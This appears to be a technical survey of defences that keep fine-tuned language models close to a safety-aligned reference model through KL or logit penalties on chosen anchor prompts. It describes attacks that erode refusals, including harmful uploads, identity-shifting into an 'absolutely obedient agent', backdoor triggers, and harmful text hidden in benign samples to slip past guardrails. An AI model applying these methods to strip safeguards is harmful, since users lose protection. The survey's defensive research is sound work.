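# Choosing anchor prompts when fine-tuning is regularized toward a safety-aligned model

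## The penalty, the reference model and the anchor set

Companies that release chatbots first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, such as a request for help with a robbery. Developers call this second stage alignment, and its most visible product is the refusal, an answer that opens with something like "I cannot" and gives no help. Many customers want a more specialised model, such as one that summarises their emails or writes their database queries, so someone trains the aligned model again on a smaller set of example prompts and answers. This last stage, called fine-tuning, can undo part of the alignment, even when the data contain nothing harmful.

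One family of defences adds a penalty to the fine-tuning. A frozen copy of the aligned model serves as the reference model, and the penalty grows as the fine-tuned model's output probabilities drift from the reference model's on a chosen set of texts, called the anchor set. The penalty is simple to write down, but choosing the anchor set is harder because a finite set of texts has to represent every harmful request a user might later type.

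Most of this research assumes a fine-tuning service, in which a customer uploads data and the provider trains the model, hosts it and returns its answers. In the setting that Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, the customer controls only the data, while the provider chooses the training algorithm and its settings and may filter or alter the data. A share p of the uploaded data, called the harmful ratio, consists of harmful requests with harmful answers, which the customer may have included deliberately or failed to notice. Benign fine-tuning is the case p = 0. The provider could in principle repeat the whole safety alignment after every job, but Huang and colleagues say providers usually do not, because the alignment data are too large to run through again for each customer and the repair may undo some of the changes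 the customer wanted. A penalty applied during fine-tuning suits this arrangement because the provider can apply it without the customer's cooperation.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

The kind of harmless data matters a good deal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven aligned chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on five ordinary datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca are instruction-style datasets, which pair varied everyday or coding requests with answers. GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical examination questions) are task-style. Each run lasted 200 steps on 1,600 examples and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With three random seeds per model, each dataset had 21 runs. Cao and colleagues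 then gave every model 288 harmful requests and counted a run as weakening refusal if the share of requests that got a compliant answer rose by at least ten percentage points.

All 21 Alpaca runs weakened refusal, as did 18 of the Dolly runs and 15 of the Code-Alpaca runs. The median rise in compliance was 22 points each for Alpaca and Dolly, and 15 for Code-Alpaca. GSM8K and MedQA changed compliance by at most a few points in every model except OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, 34 to 59% after Alpaca, and 0.3% after GSM8K.

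Alpaca doesn't encourage harmful behavior, so something else must explain the damage. One possible explanation is that much of a model's safety depends on the first few words of its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that alignment changes a model's probabilities mostly at the first few tokens of its output. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The unaligned version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 16.4% when the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I cannot".

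Fine-tuning also produces its largest gradients at the first positions of the answer. An aligned model is very confident in stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many downstream datasets don't begin with one. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the large updates caused by this mismatch also disturb the refusal openings. The timing of the damage is consistent with this. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a dataset of database queries, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 13.6% within ten steps, and was only 14.9% after more than 600. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps prevented most of the increase.

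In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its late layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the curvature associated with refusals in one block of the final layer had risen 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for a science-question task. High curvature means that a small change in the weights can change the output a lot. They also found that random subsets of the benign data did about as much damage as subsets picked for high or low conflict with safety, so a provider has little to gain from filtering out particular examples. If their account is right, a penalty only has to preserve the existing connection between detecting harm and refusing, and need not teach the model what harm is.

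Task-style data can also weaken safety. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven tasks and found that raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss of safety much larger on most of them. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although GSM8K did not harm the same model in Cao and colleagues' runs. The learning rate cannot fully explain this difference, because Cao and colleagues also used 2 × 10⁻⁴. Differences in training length, the weights trained or the test requests may account for the rest. The split between instruction-style and task-style data looks like a real tendency, but a provider could not use it to decide which jobs need protection.

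### The objective

Write p for the reference model's next-token probabilities and q for the fine-tuned model's. The training loss is then

L = L_task + λ · (1/N) · Σ D( p(· | c), q(· | c) )

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, the average of −log q over the tokens of the customer's answers, each predicted from the tokens before it. In the second term, c is a context, meaning a prompt plus whatever part of a completion precedes the token being predicted, and the sum runs over all N contexts in the anchor set. D measures how far apart two distributions are. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the average divergence relative to the task loss. With λ = 1, a change that raises the average divergence by 0.1 reduces the total loss only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.1.

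*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) uses this loss with the customer's own training data as the anchor set. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) starts from the same weighted sum but uses harmful requests as anchors and writes ρ for λ.

Fine-tuning starts from the reference model, so at the first step q equals p and the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. The first update therefore depends only on the customer's data, and the penalty affects only later updates. This matters if most of the damage comes in the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues had the same problem with a related objective and warmed up the learning rate because of it.

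The reference model also limits how safe the penalty can make the fine-tuned model, because a perfect match reproduces the reference model's faults. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and matching a fine-tuned model to it would not lower that rate.

### Two directions of KL, and squared error on logits

The usual choice for D is the KL divergence. For two distributions over the vocabulary it is

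KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

with the sum over all tokens v. The unit is the nat. KL is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. With the reference model first, as here, it is the forward KL, which Yi and colleagues use as their penalty. With the fine-tuned model first it is the reverse KL, which Qi and colleagues use to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model.

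Suppose that, on some harmful request, the reference model gives probability 0.95 to a first token that opens a refusal, and 0.05 to everything else. After fine-tuning, the refusal has 0.60 and everything else 0.40. The forward KL is

0.95 · ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.40) = 0.437 − 0.104 ≈ 0.33 nats

and the reverse KL is

0.60 · ln(0.60/0.95) + 0.40 · ln(0.40/0.05) = −0.276 + 0.832 ≈ 0.56 nats.

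Lumping the vocabulary into two groups can only understate the divergence, so the true values would be at least this large. The same sums for other degrees of drift show how the two directions part company:

| Refusal probability after fine-tuning | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 (no drift) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 4.18 | 2.91 |

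Reverse KL weights each token by its probability under the fine-tuned model, so it rises sharply when that model moves probability onto answers to which the reference model gave low probability. Forward KL weights tokens by the reference model's probabilities and grows without limit as the probability of refusal approaches zero, while reverse KL levels off just under 3.0 nats in this example. The gradients differ even more than the values. When the refusal has probability 0.60, the gradient on the gap between the two groups' scores is larger for reverse KL (0.61) than for forward KL (0.35). At 0.01, the reverse KL gradient is only 0.07, compared with 0.94 for forward KL. Forward KL is therefore better for a penalty that has to bring a model back from a large drift.

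The alternative is to penalize the squared difference between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In the example, the gap between the refusal logit and the other one shrinks from 2.94 to 0.41. Squared error counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including the tens of thousands that have almost no chance of appearing. It also penalizes adding the same constant to every logit, which leaves all probabilities unchanged. This makes it stricter than necessary for equal behaviour, though its gradient does not fade as KL's can. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), logit matching kept models close to the behaviour of the model they started from, including most of its harmful compliance.

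### An anchor is a prompt plus a completion

The training code computes the penalty by running both models on the same finished text, so neither has to generate any. At each position, it compares their predictions for the next token given the actual tokens so far. This method, called teacher forcing, works because a model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before. When the fine-tuning uses LoRA, the reference model doesn't need separate storage. Kaczér and colleagues get its predictions by switching off the added weights and running the text through again.

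A prompt alone therefore lets the penalty compare the two models only at the first token of the response. Comparing them at later tokens requires a completion, and the natural candidates are a stored refusal, the customer's own answer from the training data, or an answer generated by the reference model. The completion supplies the contexts in which the models are compared, but the penalty does not train the fine-tuned model to reproduce it. For example, if the stored text reads "I cannot help with that" and the reference model gives this opening a probability of 0.3, distribution matching will hold the fine-tuned model's probability at 0.3.

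The choice of completion affects what the penalty can detect. Qi and colleagues quote a refusal by Llama-2-7B-Chat that is 325 tokens long. If the two models differ by 0.33 nats at the first token and agree at the other 324, the average over the completion is 0.001 nats, and the penalty will have little effect at a moderate λ. The models are also quite likely to agree at the later tokens, because even an unaligned model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun one.

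Using a harmful answer as the completion raises a different problem. At later positions, the aligned model is continuing a partly written harmful answer, and it is itself unreliable there. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and matching the model at those positions would preserve that tendency. Only the prompt precedes the first position, so a penalty that puts most of its weight there depends much less on which completion is used.

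### When ordinary training amounts to matching

A provider can also match distributions without touching the loss function. For an anchor prompt, let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the reference model and the fine-tuned model give to a whole answer y. The forward KL between them splits into two sums:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln P(y) − Σ P(y) · ln Q(y)

The first sum is the negative entropy of the frozen reference model, so it stays constant during training. The second sum, including its minus sign, is the average of −ln Q(y) over answers drawn from the reference model. This is the cross-entropy, the standard fine-tuning loss, computed on the reference model's own answers. Minimizing this loss therefore also minimizes the forward KL. In the running example, the cross-entropy is 0.53 nats and the entropy is 0.20 nats, so the forward KL is 0.33 nats.

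So a provider can have the reference model answer a set of prompts, mix the answers into the customer's data, and train as usual. Researchers call this interleaving. If the loss weights all examples equally, adding one example for every four of the customer's corresponds to λ = 0.25. Kaczér and colleagues tested a version in which the aligned model writes new answers to prompts from WildGuardMix, an instruction dataset. Qi and colleagues did something similar with Alpaca prompts and called the result a "utility anchor".

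The equivalence holds on average over many samples. A single sampled answer is a noisy estimate of the full distribution, because it shows only one token at each position, while the KL penalty compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary. If training passes over the same few stored answers many times, the model can memorize them and drift from the reference model even as the loss keeps falling. The equivalence also requires sampling from the reference model's actual probabilities. By default, Qi and colleagues generated text with a setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.6. In the running example, such a setting would produce a refusal every time, so the fine-tuned model would learn a refusal probability of 1.00 instead of the reference model's 0.95.

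Training on fixed refusals (supervised replay) goes further in that direction by replacing the reference model's distribution with one that puts all its weight on a single text. If the fine-tuned model's refusal probability is back at the reference model's 0.95, the forward KL is zero and no longer pushes the probability up. The supervised loss is still −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and it drops to 0.01 if the probability rises to 0.99, which raises the forward KL from 0 to 0.04. The two objectives are nearly the same on a request that the reference model always refuses in the same words, but on other requests they are minimized at different refusal probabilities. Supervised replay can improve on a reference model that refuses too rarely, but it doesn't specify how much refusal is enough. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, it reduced harmful compliance well below the starting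 model's level but also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

### Where anchors come from, and what studies measure

The easiest anchors to obtain are the customer's own training data, which the provider already has. A benign upload contains no harmful requests, so matching the reference model on it protects refusals only indirectly. Curated harmful requests target refusals directly, but the provider must collect and keep them; Yi and colleagues use 100 by default. Generic instruction data such as Alpaca cover a wide range of ordinary requests and are also easy to obtain. The remaining source is synthetic prompts, which the model being fine-tuned or another model generates. Zhang and colleagues describe existing methods that generate safety data this way, but object that these methods often need a stronger outside model or hand-written templates for particular areas of harm.

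To judge any of these, a study needs a rate of harmful compliance, the percentage of harmful test requests that get an answer judged unsafe. Some researchers call it the attack success rate and others the harmful score. The judge is nearly always another language model, and the rules for what counts as unsafe vary. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only those graded 5. Cao and colleagues counted any answer that gave substantive help, even if the help was partial and came with a disclaimer. Yi and colleagues counted any answer flagged by the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B. Differences in the rate are therefore much more informative within one study than between studies.

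A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score if only harmful compliance were measured. Measuring over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests, reveals this failure. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard test for it with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Many studies don't measure over-refusal. Huang and colleagues recommend two metrics in their survey, the harmful score and accuracy on the customer's task, and Yi and colleagues report the same two.

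Task performance is usually accuracy on held-out examples of the customer's task or, for summaries, overlap in wording with a reference summary. It needs to be measured alongside safety because a λ large enough to stop the model from changing at all would preserve every refusal but also prevent the model from learning the task.

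## Anchoring on the user's own training data

Anchoring on the user's training data takes little extra compute, because the fine-tuned model already runs on every example and the penalty adds only one pass through the reference model. Learning without Forgetting, an image-recognition method, used a new task's data this way long before anyone applied the idea to refusals.

The catch is that the task loss and the penalty then act on the same tokens. Write d for the distribution of next tokens in the customer's data after some context. If both terms average over the same positions and D is the forward KL, the total loss is lowest at

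q = (d + λp) / (1 + λ)

The fine-tuned model learns a blend of the data and the reference model: 91% data and 9% reference model with λ = 0.1, and half of each with λ = 1. These proportions are only a guide, because a real model cannot fit every context separately and training usually stops before the minimum. But they show why a larger λ slows learning on every training example, harmful or not.

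### Holding the opening tokens in place

Qi and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind in June 2024. It limits how far the fine-tuned model can move at each position of the answer, with the tightest limits near the start. With y_t for the customer's token at position t, the loss for one answer is

L = −Σ (2/β_t) · ln σ( β_t · ln( q(y_t) / p(y_t) ) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β_t sets the strength at position t. This loss replaces the ordinary task loss, and it compares the two models only on the customer's token, not on the whole vocabulary. Qi and colleagues derive it from a reinforcement-learning objective that has a separate KL penalty at each position.

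The gradient equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight, 2/(1 + r^β), where r is the ratio q(y_t)/p(y_t). At the start of training, r and the weight are both 1. The weight falls as the customer's token becomes more likely than it was in the reference model. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as in the reference model, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four, and 0.89 after that.

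The early positions get the tight limits because attacks are most damaging there. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and the model's output distribution changed most at the first few tokens. Suppose the aligned model opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" one time in ten thousand. By the time that probability has risen a hundredfold, to just 1%, the weight has dropped to 0.18.

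Qi and colleagues tried the constraint against three attacks. One used the 100 harmful examples. Another, identity shifting, taught the model to describe itself as an absolutely obedient agent. The third planted a backdoor, a trigger phrase that unlocks harmful answers. They also fine-tuned on three benign tasks, and ran every test with and without the ten-step learning-rate warm-up. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent:

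| Training data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Constraint | Constraint, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Summaries (SAMSum) | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

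The constraint and the warm-up together worked much better against the attacks than the warm-up alone. On benign data, the warm-up alone did nearly as well as the combination. The quality of summaries and queries barely changed, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

Applying the same limit at every position worked less well. With β = 0.1, the harmful examples still raised the attack success rate to 86.2%. With β = 2, the rate was 0.5%, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before fine-tuning.

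The weight is always positive, so this loss, unlike a KL penalty, can slow the drift but never pull the model back. A long enough run might therefore weaken the protection. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later tested the constraint on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 5,000 training examples, 500 of them harmful. The fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers to 45.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when the task was classifying news or film reviews, and to 80% when it was GSM8K. Ordinary fine-tuning gave about 95% in each case. The GSM8K model's accuracy also did not improve, starting at 56.6% and ending at 56.0%. These runs lasted about 7,500 steps, while the attack with 100 examples lasted at most 50. The models, learning rates and judges also differed, so run length is only one possible explanation.

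### A KL penalty on every training token

Kaczér and colleagues applied the plain KL penalty, over the whole vocabulary, to the customer's data. They wanted to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave harmfully on unrelated questions. Their four datasets pair innocent requests with subtly harmful answers: code with hidden security holes, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples.

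To measure broad misalignment, they asked each model eight open-ended questions in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also asked held-out questions from the training domain, to see whether the model had learned the narrow behaviour. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with λ = 0.1 where the penalty applied:

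| Dataset | Broad, no penalty | Broad, penalty | In-domain, no penalty | In-domain, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

Broad misalignment fell by at least 90% on every dataset, and the answers became more coherent. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where misalignment on Legal fell from 40.83% to 5.83%. Each score comes from a single run. The paper also reports 2.96% for the 7B model on Legal at the same λ, which gives some idea of the noise.

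Kaczér and colleagues treat the drop in in-domain misalignment as a drawback, because the model has learned less from the customer's data. The penalty would also limit learning from good data, even though a provider might be glad that a customer's model gives less bad medical advice. How much the penalty reduces learning depends on the dataset. On Code, λ = 0.03 cut broad misalignment to 0.54% and left in-domain misalignment almost unchanged at 50.23%. On Legal, the same λ left broad misalignment at 18.38%, while λ = 0.3 nearly eliminated both broad and in-domain misalignment.

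An arithmetic task that changes the meaning of the operators tested learning on harmless data. Tier 0 uses ordinary arithmetic. In tier 1 the plus and times signs trade places, so "4 + 2" equals 8, and tiers 2 and 3 change more of the signs. Without the penalty, the fine-tuned model got 30.0%, 34.3% and 37.7% of answers exactly right in tiers 1, 2 and 3. With it, the scores were 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before fine-tuning. Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic was higher with the penalty (48.2%) than without it (37.0%).

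The blend formula does not predict such a complete failure. With λ = 0.1 and forward KL, the trained model should still give the new answer a probability of at least 0.91. With reverse KL, it would be about 0.69, even if the reference model had given that answer one chance in a million. One epoch may have been too short, or the code may sum the divergence over tokens instead of averaging it, which would make the penalty many times stronger for the same λ. A provider would need to retest λ in its own training code before relying on 0.1.

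The penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before fine-tuning, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% with the penalty. The results may differ because, in the swapped arithmetic, the reference model is confident in an answer that the data contradict. The Faroese answers are phrases from the passage, so the reference model probably gives the right words at least some probability.

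Kaczér and colleagues also tried the penalty during reinforcement learning on GSM8K, with three random seeds. Accuracy of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty and to 87.7% with a coefficient of 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with a coefficient of 1. Interleaving selected instruction data reduced broad misalignment about as well as the penalty and did not stop the model from learning the swapped arithmetic.

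These experiments don't show whether the models would still refuse harmful requests, since none of the evaluation questions tests refusal directly. The protection may also be short-lived. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment spread again.

### When the upload contains harmful answers

To see the harmful-prefix problem, suppose a customer's example pairs a request for bomb-making instructions with an answer that begins "Sure, here are the steps". At the first position of the answer, the reference model predicts a refusal. A few tokens later, teacher forcing has put the start of the harmful answer into the context, and the reference model often predicts a continuation of that answer.

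Qi and colleagues found that the rate of harmful continuations was already 42.1% after five tokens of a harmful answer, and rose to 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty. So for most of such an answer, the penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to a distribution that already favours compliance.

The first position is still useful, but the penalty there competes directly with the task loss. If the reference model refuses with probability 0.95 and every training example complies, the blend formula gives a refusal probability of 0.95λ/(1 + λ). This is 0.09 at λ = 0.1, and refusal becomes more likely than not only when λ exceeds 1.1. At that point, the reference model also makes up more than half of the blend on the customer's legitimate examples.

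A better reference model would reduce the problem. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, using 256 harmful requests mixed with ordinary ones. When given the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, this model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time. But combining it with their constrained loss did not consistently help further. In the attack with 100 harmful examples, the success rate was 5.2% when they started from this model and 4.6% when they started from the original.

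### PACT: safety tokens and a second view of the reference model

Wang and colleagues designed PACT, published in March 2026, for uploads that contain harmful answers. Like the plain KL method, it computes its penalty on the customer's own examples, but only over a small set of "safety tokens". At each position it also mixes in a second prediction from the reference model.

To find the safety tokens, the provider needs harmful prompts and the base model from before alignment. Wang and colleagues took harmful questions from the WildJailbreak collection and had the aligned model answer them safely. They then ran both models over these answers and recorded how much more probability the aligned model gave to each token in the vocabulary. The 50 tokens with the largest average difference became the safety tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B they include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma.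 The provider does this once for each model it offers, and the customer's training run doesn't use the harmful prompts.

To check that these tokens affect refusal, Wang and colleagues changed the tokens' logits while the base model generated text. Adding 5 to the logit of each safety token cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they did the same to 50 random tokens, the rate was 35.0%.

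The penalty is a forward KL restricted to the safety tokens. It weights the reference model's probability for each token by that token's average difference, then rescales the weighted probabilities to sum to one. It doesn't weight the fine-tuned model's probabilities, so the penalty is generally not at its minimum when the two models are equal. If two tokens are equally likely under the reference model but one has three times the weight, the penalty pushes the fine-tuned model towards a ratio of 3 to 1. PACT can therefore act from the first training step and push the fine-tuned model beyond the reference model.

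If the code rescales the fine-tuned model's probabilities as well, the restricted KL penalty depends only on how probability is divided among the safety tokens. The model could then shift probability from all of them to "Sure" in equal proportion without increasing the penalty. Wang and colleagues found, however, that the safety tokens' logits fell much less with PACT than under ordinary fine-tuning.

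For the second prediction, the reference model reads only the answer so far, without the customer's prompt. PACT averages the two sets of logits, giving a share c to the version without the prompt:

c = σ( I_ft − I_post )

Each I is the fraction of the safety tokens needed to cover 90% of their total probability. I_ft comes from the fine-tuned model with the full context, and I_post from the reference model without the prompt. Wang and colleagues interpret a widely spread distribution as a sign that harmful text has weakened the refusal. Because both fractions lie between 0 and 1, c stays between 0.27 and 0.73, so the mixing never stops at early positions, even on harmless data. It fades out at later positions.

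Removing the prompt doesn't remove the harmful prefix, since the earlier answer tokens are still in the context. Even so, this step made the largest difference when Wang and colleagues added the parts of PACT one at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, with 10% harmful data, and measured unsafe answers on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests:

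| Penalty | StrongREJECT (%) | HarmBench (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the full vocabulary | 36.74 | 73.00 | 89.30 |
| Safety tokens only | 25.88 | 69.00 | 88.50 |
| With token weights | 18.85 | 51.50 | 89.20 |
| With the no-prompt prediction | 6.71 | 10.50 | 88.70 |
| With fading at later positions | 5.75 | 13.50 | 89.10 |

The full-vocabulary result is a reason to be cautious about the plain KL penalty, which reduced unsafe answers on HarmBench only from 95% to 73% even though just a tenth of the data was harmful.

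On the same model, the complete method gave a HarmBench rate of 20.5% after training on film reviews and 29.5% after GSM8K, where accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. All three HarmBench rates remain above the model's 7% before fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate fell from 9.5% before fine-tuning to 0% after GSM8K, which exact matching could not have achieved. Raising the harmful ratio to 30% did not weaken the protection on the news task, and examples that open with a refusal but later turn harmful did little damage on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

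There is little evidence on how well PACT works for benign uploads. With no harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning on the news task raised the HarmBench rate only from 7% to 8%, so PACT had little damage to prevent. With PACT, the rate was 6%, but it reduced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Data like Alpaca, which weaken refusals far more, would have been a harder test.

### Safety token regularization: three words from a refusal

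Guessing which words begin a refusal does not require harmful prompts. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) takes "I", "cannot" and "can't" from the stock refusals of aligned models. Its method, safety token regularization, penalizes the squared difference between the fine-tuned and aligned models' logits for one or more of these words at every position in the customer's data.

Holding a token's logit constant does not hold its probability constant, because the probability also depends on every other logit. If "I" has a logit 3 points above "Sure" and they are the only options, "I" has a probability of 0.95. If fine-tuning then raises the logit of "Sure" by 8 points, the probability of "I" drops below 0.01, while the penalty on "I" stays at zero. The method therefore relies on fine-tuning not raising other logits in this way.

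Bach and Tran fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with two sizes of LoRA, after which 23.7% and 31.7% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful. Constraining only the logit of "I" reduced these rates to 2.9% and 0%. For the larger Llama 3 model, the rate fell from about 14% to between 1.5% and 3.1%, close to the original model's 1.4%. The constraint only slightly reduced learning. In one comparison, the loss on held-out Alpaca data rose from 0.79 to 0.81 while the attack success rate fell from 16.7% to 0.58%.

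Bach and Tran also trained on PureBad, a set of 100 harmful examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 62.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and never with the penalty. For the Llama 3 model, the rate was 47.3% without the penalty, 13.5% when the penalty held "I", 7.7% when it held "cannot" and 4.0% when it held both. The last two rates are below the model's original 12.7%, which Bach and Tran take as a sign that the method can improve on the reference model. It isn't obvious why it would, since the penalty is smallest when the logits match the reference model's.

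The choice of tokens may matter less than it seems. Bach and Tran found that holding the logits of randomly chosen tokens on Alpaca also made the model safer. One explanation is that every logit is computed from the same internal state, so holding a few of them limits how far that state can move. Random tokens had no effect in PACT, but the two results need not conflict, because Wang and colleagues raised scores during generation rather than restraining training.

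The two studies used different models, data and tests, so their results don't show which method is better. Both measured harmful answers and task performance but not over-refusal. That is a serious gap for methods that keep words such as "cannot" likely, because some of the safety may come from a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are harmless.

### Raising the weight on risky batches

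Harmless examples need a low λ and harmful ones need a high λ, so a risk-weighted penalty adjusts λ for each batch instead of using a single value. Before each update, either a model called a safety critic scores the batch for harmfulness, or a small predictor estimates harmfulness from the internal activations of the model being trained. The higher the estimate, the higher λ is set. In the blend formula, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 increases the reference model's share from 9% to 91%, so the model would learn very little from a flagged batch.

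This removes much of the interference with legitimate tasks if the flags are accurate, but it doesn't solve the harmful-prefix problem. In the middle of a harmful answer, the reference distribution may already favour compliance, and a high λ keeps the model closer to it. Dropping the flagged examples would avoid this, but each false alarm would then remove legitimate data from the customer's training set.

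Risk scores also do little to prevent the damage from benign data. If the damage doesn't depend on particular examples, as Guo and colleagues found, there may be no risky batches. λ would then stay low throughout and protect refusals no more than a weak constant penalty would.

Attackers can also hide harmful text from the critic. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) embedded harmful questions and answers inside otherwise benign training examples. Representative guardrails often failed to detect them when judging each example as a whole, and a batch-level flag is even coarser. Their defence, Dual-Reference SFT, regularizes training token by token. It uses a contrastive loss adapted from preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another.

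## Task data and stored harmful requests compared in one study

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compares the customer's data with stored harmful requests as anchors by running one method of each kind under the same conditions. It treats the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an earlier skill while learning a new one, and takes both methods from research on that problem.

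### The two penalties and the protocol

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, designed the image-recognition method of that name (LwF) for cases where the earlier training data are no longer available. Alssum and colleagues apply it to the customer's data and match hidden states:

L_LwF = L_task + β · E_user ‖ h(x) − h_ref(x) ‖²

E_user is the average over the customer's data, and h is the last hidden state, a vector that the model's output layer converts into logits. The subscript "ref" marks the reference model.

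Dark Experience Replay (DER) keeps a small buffer of old examples instead. In the original version, by Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, the logits to be matched come from many points in the network's training. Alssum and colleagues take them all from the finished aligned model:

L_DER = L_task + λ · E_buffer ‖ f(x) − z ‖²

Here f(x) is the fine-tuned model's logits and z is the stored logits. Each buffer entry also contains a refusal, but this loss doesn't train the model to reproduce it, so DER is distribution matching, not supervised replay. The formula shows only the prompt x, but the code presumably compares logits on the refusal that follows it, as DER does in a later study, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*.

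Alssum and colleagues started from the unaligned LLaMA2-7B, not a released chat model, and aligned it themselves on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then trained LoRA weights for three passes over 5,000 GSM8K problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative (SST2), or 10,000 Python tasks. The DER buffer held 250 or 500 examples, 5% of the size of the task data. Attack success is the average over three sets of harmful requests, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge.

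The study used its own safety alignment, which affects how far the results carry over. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K raised attack success to 66.0% in this study, but Llama-2-7B-Chat reached only 3.3% after fine-tuning on GSM8K in Qi and colleagues' runs. An alignment based on 10,000 supervised examples is probably much easier to undo. The buffer also comes from the same data used to train the reference model to refuse, which a provider building on another company's aligned model would usually not have.

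### Harmless uploads

With no harmful examples in the upload, both penalties prevented nearly all of the damage (all figures in percent):

| Method | GSM8K: attack success | GSM8K: accuracy | SST2: attack success | SST2: accuracy | Code: attack success | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
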